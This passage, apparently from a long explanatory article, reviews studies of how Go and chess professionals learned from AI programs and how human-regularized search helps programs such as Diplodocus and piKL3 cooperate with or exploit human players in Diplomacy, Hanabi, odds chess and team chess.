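The gap hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when professionals could study AlphaGo's published games but not use the program. It narrowed markedly after Leela Zero came out in October 2017. Players could then enter any position and see the program's candidate moves, each with an estimated chance of winning and a predicted continuation.

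Men in South Korea must serve 18 to 24 months in the military. Shin and colleagues treated professional players in the army as having no access to AI programs and compared them with players who had access. Only the players with access improved significantly after Leela Zero's release.

They conclude that people learn much better from a program's reasoning than from its moves alone. That fits the data, but Leela Zero also let players check any position they liked, and by then players had had more time to absorb the new ideas. Soldiers probably had less time to practise and fewer strong opponents, so the comparison with them may overstate the effect of AI.

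The improvement was limited to each player's first 50 moves. From move 51 to move 140, the gap after Leela Zero's release was about the same as before AlphaGo. This fits Gao's finding that agreement with KataGo grew mainly in the opening.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) is a revised version of the study that found a 30.5% improvement in professional moves. It also covers only the opening, in this case the first 30 moves of each game. It adds direct evidence that players were copying what they had learned. Professionals are not allowed to use programs during tournament games, yet their moves matched Leela Zero's first choice more often after 2017.

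The match rate rose by 3.1 percentage points more for players under 27 than for older ones. The difference shrank to 2.5 points when Choi and colleagues counted any of the program's top three moves as a match, and to 1.8 points when they counted any of the top five. Younger players seem to have learned the program's first-choice moves in particular. Older players probably used the programs too, so this comparison understates the total effect of AI.

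Both studies judged the moves with Leela Zero, and Korea's national team had trained with it. If Leela Zero was biased toward moves that didn't help it win, players who adopted those moves would appear to improve. The rise in agreement is therefore more certain than the rise in quality. KataGo's evaluations of the longer record of games make it unlikely that the improvement is only apparent, although KataGo learned in a similar way and may share some of Leela Zero's biases.

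### New openings, but less variety

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *The dual edges of AI* that professionals' play in the corners of the board became less varied, though trying new moves might be expected to make it more varied. They examined the first eight moves in each corner in 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021, and counted 80,952 different sequences.

The sequence that became most popular after 2017 had almost never occurred before. Its share soon reached 18.7%, while the previously popular sequences rapidly disappeared. For about 15 years, the four most common sequences had together made up 8% to 13% of the total, and their share then rose to as much as 37%.

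A measure of concentration called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index shows how large the change was. It is the sum of the squared shares,

H = s₁² + s₂² + … ,

and equals the probability that two corners picked at random contain the same sequence. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. The reciprocal, 1/H, is the number of equally popular sequences that would give the same concentration, so the effective number of choices fell from about 200 to about 20.

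The best players converged most on the same corner sequences. In 2021, ten sequences accounted for 66.8% of the corners that players in the top tenth of the rankings started, compared with 52.6% for players in the bottom tenth. The researchers suggest that top players can work out why a program's move is good and how to continue after it, whereas weaker professionals find it harder to use an unexplained recommendation.

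The increase in new moves is compatible with the loss of variety among players. When many professionals adopt the same new sequence, their play differs from past games but becomes more alike.

Convergence makes people easier to predict if the predictor has learned the newer style of play. In Carlson's Go experiment, KataGo's human network matched 52.1% of professional moves from 2014–15 and 55.5% from 2025, although the latest year it accepts as input is 2023. The two sets of games may differ in other ways, so convergence is only one possible explanation for the increase.

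### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Go professionals had to work out for themselves what to learn from Go programs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero's chess network that were new to people and teach them to four grandmasters.

They compared lines of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines that its search had rejected. A position produces a list of numbers z inside the network. For each candidate idea, they looked for another list v, with as few large entries as possible, such that

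v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at every step, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A v that satisfies this condition marks something that AlphaZero's preferred line contains more of, such as active pieces. They reversed the inequality for plans that prevent something.

To test whether each pattern could be taught, the team showed examples of it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept the pattern only if that version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those patterns could be described just as well with the network's responses to human games as with its responses to AlphaZero's own games.

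Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the remaining ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

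*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), lists three of the four players with ratings between 2700 and 2800. Their initial score of 25% is far below the rate at which players of that strength usually match an engine, because the team deliberately picked difficult positions where two versions of AlphaZero had disagreed about the best move.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakened pawn allowed a queen sacrifice a few moves later. Each part of this plan is familiar to strong players, but the grandmaster had not thought of combining them.

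The grandmasters' scores improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one unsuccessful case, AlphaZero played for space and active pieces rather than winning back a pawn or bringing its king to safety. The grandmaster had found the right move in a puzzle of this type before the lesson but rejected the right move in a new puzzle afterwards.

The experiment had no control group, so part of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second test. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, but the counts they give for the 13 ideas imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still more than twice that, but the evidence is weaker than they reported. They also did not test whether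 the grandmasters used the ideas in later games.

### Match rates depend on when people played

An unchanged engine can become better at predicting people as they adopt the moves that engines prefer, but a network trained to imitate people can become worse as their play changes. A network trained only on Go games from before 2016 would keep predicting corner sequences that professionals have largely abandoned, and would miss the one that later became the most popular. Comparing how well an engine and an imitator predict people therefore requires testing both on games from the same years and training the imitator on recent games.

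## When does winning depend on predicting people?

A program can win at chess or Go without predicting its opponent, because perfect play guarantees at least a certain result against anyone. There is no such guarantee in games with partners or more than two players, where the best move depends on what the others will do. In the board game Diplomacy, a program that learned only by playing against itself beat top players in a two-player version, but scored below average among six human-like programs in the full game. Even in chess, a model of human error helps a program that starts a piece down or shares its moves with a weaker partner.

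### Why chess and Go are special

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the first player can guarantee some score v, and the second player can prevent them from getting more. In a balanced game, v is an even score, so a perfect player does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

This is why self-play can work without human games. Suppose two training runs find different perfect policies. The first scores at least v against anyone, and the second, playing the other side, concedes at most v to anyone. When they meet, the first scores exactly v, although they never trained together. For the same reason, a perfect player can ignore human habits and still score at least v.

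But v is only a minimum. A perfect policy need not win as often as possible against opponents who make mistakes.

### Learning the wrong convention

Now suppose two allies must attack the same place on the same turn. Each earns the points shown.

| | Partner attacks north | Partner attacks south |
|---|---|---|
| Program attacks north | 9 | 0 |
| Program attacks south | 0 | 10 |

Attacking north together and attacking south together are both self-consistent conventions, because neither player gains by changing alone. A program that starts by playing randomly against a copy of itself averages 4.5 points when it attacks north and 5 when it attacks south. Training therefore moves it towards attacking south, until it earns the maximum of 10 points in every game.

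If an agent that learned to attack south through self-play then joins people who attack north 90% of the time, it averages one point, while attacking north would average 8.1. Attacking south is the better choice only if more than 9/19 of partners (about 47%) do it. More self-play won't correct the mistake, because the copy it trains with always attacks south too. If training had started from the human habit of attacking north 90% of the time, self-play would have strengthened that habit.

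Language is an extreme case. Programs that had to invent a language to talk to each other would almost certainly not come up with English (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*).

### Self-play from scratch in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold, move, carry another unit across water, or support a unit, including another player's. A supporting order works only if it exactly matches the order it supports. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they can cooperate only through their orders.

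If nobody wins outright, a player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. A player with ten centres, facing three rivals with eight each, scores 34%. Seven equally good players each average one seventh, or 14.3%.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top players, or 78% after a correction for luck. But a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of their games.

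For the full game, the team placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games.

| Single program | Six copies of | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play started from human data | SearchBot | 36.3% |
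| Self-play started from human data | DORA | 3.2% |

A difference in skill alone can't explain the results in the first two rows, because a stronger program should do well in both settings. The two DORA runs differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among copies of the other, as one would expect if each had settled on its own conventions.

The wrong conventions don't always outweigh skill. DORA scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, an older and weaker imitation network.

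The program that started from human data used a human policy to propose moves throughout training, while self-play improved how it evaluated positions. It did very well among SearchBots, but Jacob and colleagues found that its own policy matched only 37.8% of human orders, though DORA's matched just 29.1%. A program can therefore fit in with human-like players well enough to beat them without predicting their individual orders especially well.

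### Searching for good replies to human-like play

Tree search of the kind used in chess doesn't work when players move simultaneously. Jacob and colleagues therefore built piKL-hedge, which applies the KL penalty for departing from a human policy to an older method called hedge. It chooses a move as follows:

1. A network trained on human games proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player. An action is a complete set of orders for that player's units.
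2. Another network trained on human games estimates every player's score after any combination of these actions.
3. The program simulates the turn many times. In each round, every player draws an action from their current policy. The program then calculates what each of a player's candidate actions would have scored against the others' choices, and keeps a running average, Q(a).
4. After each round, the program makes each player's probability of choosing action a proportional to

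   exp((Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ)),

   where τ(a) is the action's probability under the human policy, λ is the weight of the penalty, and κ shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.
5. The program draws its real action from the average of its policies over all the rounds.

When κ is close to zero, the probabilities become proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), the formula for a fallible player. But Q now depends on the other players' policies, which the penalty also keeps close to human play.

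In the attack example, suppose the human policy goes north 90% of the time and both players have the same λ. Both conventions are self-consistent when λ is small, but above about 1.85 points only the northern one is, so the search can settle only on north.

Jacob and colleagues tested one copy of piKL-hedge against six copies of the imitation network. Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, so the useful values of λ are much smaller than in the example.

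| λ | Score among six imitation networks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| No penalty | 46.5% |

With λ at 0.1, the program matched human orders about as often as the imitation network did, and scored well above the 14.3% that an equally strong player would get. Jacob and colleagues describe this as a 1.4-fold improvement. With λ at 0.001, the program scored higher than the search without a penalty, and its match rate with human orders was about six percentage points higher.

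In the chess and Go tests, letting the search depart further from the human policy always made the program stronger. In Diplomacy, letting it depart too far made the program weaker. The search also predicted people better than imitation did in chess and Go, but it never clearly did so in Diplomacy.

The test overstates piKL-hedge's strength because its opponents were the same network it used to model them. In a mixed pool of eight programs, it scored 32.9% with λ at 0.001, and a similar search without the penalty scored 31.3%. With standard errors of 0.7 points, the difference is only weak evidence of an advantage.

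### Adding the human policy to self-play

Bakhtin and colleagues then used this kind of search during training. Their program, Diplodocus, plays all seven sides and runs the search on every turn. One network learns to predict the expected scores from the search, another learns to propose the actions to which the search gives the most weight, and both guide the next games. The human policy in the penalty never changes, which limits how far the conventions can drift.

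The search also draws a different λ for each simulated player in each round. The larger the λ, the more the player follows habit rather than pursuing a high score. Diplodocus itself plays with a very small λ after the first turn, so it tries to win while expecting the others to behave more like people. On the first turn it uses a larger λ, which makes its openings more varied and more human.

The team tested four programs in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The ranks below order the 43 participants who played at least five games by Elo rating.

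| Player | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Best-ranked person | 25% | 6 points | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

Diplodocus-High was trained with higher values of λ, and so stronger penalties, than the other version of Diplodocus. The margins of error are too wide to show that either version is better than the best people, but both clearly did better than DORA. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which player was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

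BRBot trained only to do as well as possible against the imitation network. This would be the ideal training if that network predicted people perfectly. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that the network makes more serious blunders than people do, so BRBot may learn to rely on mistakes that people won't make. Its score against people was too close to Diplodocus's to show whether this happened. The difference was much clearer among a varied set of programs, where BRBot scored 18% and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28–29%.

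Starting from human data was not enough. A program that began with human-trained networks but had no penalty drifted away from human moves during self-play and scored 15% in the same test. Diplodocus-High kept predicting human moves well as it became stronger.

### Hanabi, where everyone is a partner

Hanabi is a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and must play five suits in order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can spend one of a limited supply of tokens to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game with no points.

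Hints are scarce in Hanabi, so good teams give them extra meanings. A hint about one card might mean "play this now" under one convention and "keep this" under another. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) gives a similar example from another cooperative game, in which three policies were all optimal in self-play but one was clearly easier for people to work with. The paper also reports that people and programs cooperated much better in Hanabi when the people knew the written instructions that had shaped the program's strategy.

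Jacob and colleagues added the human-policy penalty to a Hanabi search, using an imitation network trained on about 236,000 two-player games. In the table, both players use the same program and always play the move it ranks highest.

| Program | Human moves matched | Average score with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network alone | 63.6% | 19.7 |
| Search, λ = 2 | 62.4% | 22.9 |
| Search, λ = 1 | 60.2% | 23.4 |
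| Search, λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.7 |
| Search, no penalty | 25.3% | 20.0 |

With λ at 10, the search predicted people about as well as imitation did and still scored 22.0. Removing the penalty made both prediction and play worse. Each player's search assumes that the partner follows the human policy, but without the penalty neither player does. When only one player searched without a penalty, the team scored 22.8.

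These scores are for programs playing with themselves. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tested programs as partners for people. They used searches with several values of λ to generate games by human-like players of different strengths, and trained a model on those games. They then trained a program to be a good partner for that model, with a slight preference for human moves. During play, a search corrected serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

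The study compared this program, piKL3, with one trained just to partner the imitation network. Each of 56 testers also played with a human expert, without knowing who their partner was.

| Tester's own description | With a human expert | With the simpler program | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (17 people) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Expert (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
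| All, including 2 newcomers | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

Both programs had higher average scores than the human experts, but the lead is uncertain because the standard errors were 1.3 to 1.5 points. The experts did much better with each other than with either program. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because experts share a few well-known sets of conventions, while the programs learned from a site with fewer experts. Skill evidently couldn't make up for having a partner who interpreted the hints differently.

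In a later test, experts played repeatedly with both programs. piKL3 averaged 22.2 points and the simpler program 21.2, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.097).

Programs trained without human data do worse with human-like partners than programs trained to play with such partners. Hu and colleagues report scores of about 16 for the first group and 23 for the second when each is paired with a network that imitates human players. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second group practised with the partner used in the test. The problem remains open, and the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which tests new Hanabi programs by pairing them with imitations of human players, calls for methods that need less human data. It also notes that only games with people can fully validate those imitations.

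### Chess with a piece missing

A chess program that starts without a knight or a queen would usually lose to a perfect opponent whatever it played, so assuming perfect play doesn't help it choose a move. Suppose a particular opponent would go wrong 5% of the time after one move, and 20% of the time after another that gives up a further pawn. The pawn sacrifice is the better choice. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler wrote that finding the best moves matters much less in such games than creating and maintaining tension.

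Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, showed that searching more can make a program weaker when it plays without a queen. In ordinary tree search, the opponent's simulated replies get better as the search grows. Joshi's method searches those replies normally up to a fixed number of visits, then freezes each reply's share of the visits and picks replies at random in those proportions. The simulated opponent therefore stays fallible while the program's own moves improve. Both versions of Leela played without a queen against the same opponent.

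| Positions searched per move | Wins, ordinary search | Wins, fallible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Joshi reports that the change added about 150 Elo points to Leela's results against people online. The frozen replies come from Leela's own short search, not from human games, so the gain shows that it helps to expect mistakes, but not that it helps to predict exactly which ones people make.

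Leela's developers also trained networks specifically for these games. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) describes training on knight-odds games against an engine that imitated strong human play. Before that, the developers had adjusted an ordinary network to account for a weaker opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that this worked poorly when more material was missing, especially bishops. The network seemed to evaluate positions as if the missing bishops were still on the board.

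Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives results against two grandmasters with almost the same rating. Playing without a knight, the older version lost to David Navara in March 2024, with two wins, two draws and six losses. In December 2024, the version with the special network beat Awonder Liang with six wins, seven draws and one loss. The change is large, but two short matches against different people can't measure the network's effect precisely.

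People do better with more time. Benjamin won his eight-game match at knight odds in January 2025, with an hour per player plus 30 seconds a move, though the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* describes it as close. In blitz, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (lkaufman, 2025).

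Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers slower games played at rook odds in November 2025. Against players with an average rating of 2166, Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, which gave it a performance rating of 2321. In blitz games at the same odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, its performance rating was 2909. In every game Leela lost in Jerusalem, its opponent scored at least 97% on Lichess's measure of accuracy.

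The Jerusalem games also show how misjudging an opponent can hurt results. Leela is set up to play every opponent as if they were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw by repetition. Weaker players accept the draw, although Leela would probably have beaten many of them.

The newest results are for games in which Leela gives up its queen and the opponent starts without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered a prize to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 blitz games. In more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, only grandmaster Jeffery Xiong had a winning score against Leela, 20 to 14.

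None of these reports measures how often the special networks match human moves. But according to the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the developers choose new networks and search settings mainly by testing them against networks trained on human games.

### Chess with a weaker partner

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studies team chess, in which a strong engine and a weak one play the same side. In the main tests, the weak partner was Maia 1100. In one format, a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it. In the other, called hand and brain, the strong engine names a type of piece and Maia chooses a move for a piece of that type.

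They built three kinds of strong partner. The first adds tree search to Maia. The second uses a model of Maia to look a short way ahead and picks the move or piece type with the best average outcome. The third is a version of Leela with extra training in team games. All three scored above 50% in both formats against teams led by ordinary Leela.

The short look-ahead did best in the coin-toss format, with 66.5%, but scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Maia with search did best at hand and brain, with about 60%, but scored 0.5% against Leela alone. Maia without search did badly in the same role, so weakness does not explain why the other two were good partners.

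Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move in the coin-toss games lowered a team's chance of winning. The look-ahead engine's moves lowered it by 1.37 percentage points on average, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But the engine's Maia partner lowered it by 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. The engine more than made up for its slightly weaker moves by leaving its partner positions that Maia could handle and giving the opposing Maia more chances to make mistakes.

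Nakamura has described doing something similar when he plays hand and brain with a weaker partner, often choosing a worse move because it suits the partner. The engines had an easier task, since two of the three used Maia itself to model Maia. A human partner would be harder to predict, and there appears to be no published test of these engines with people.
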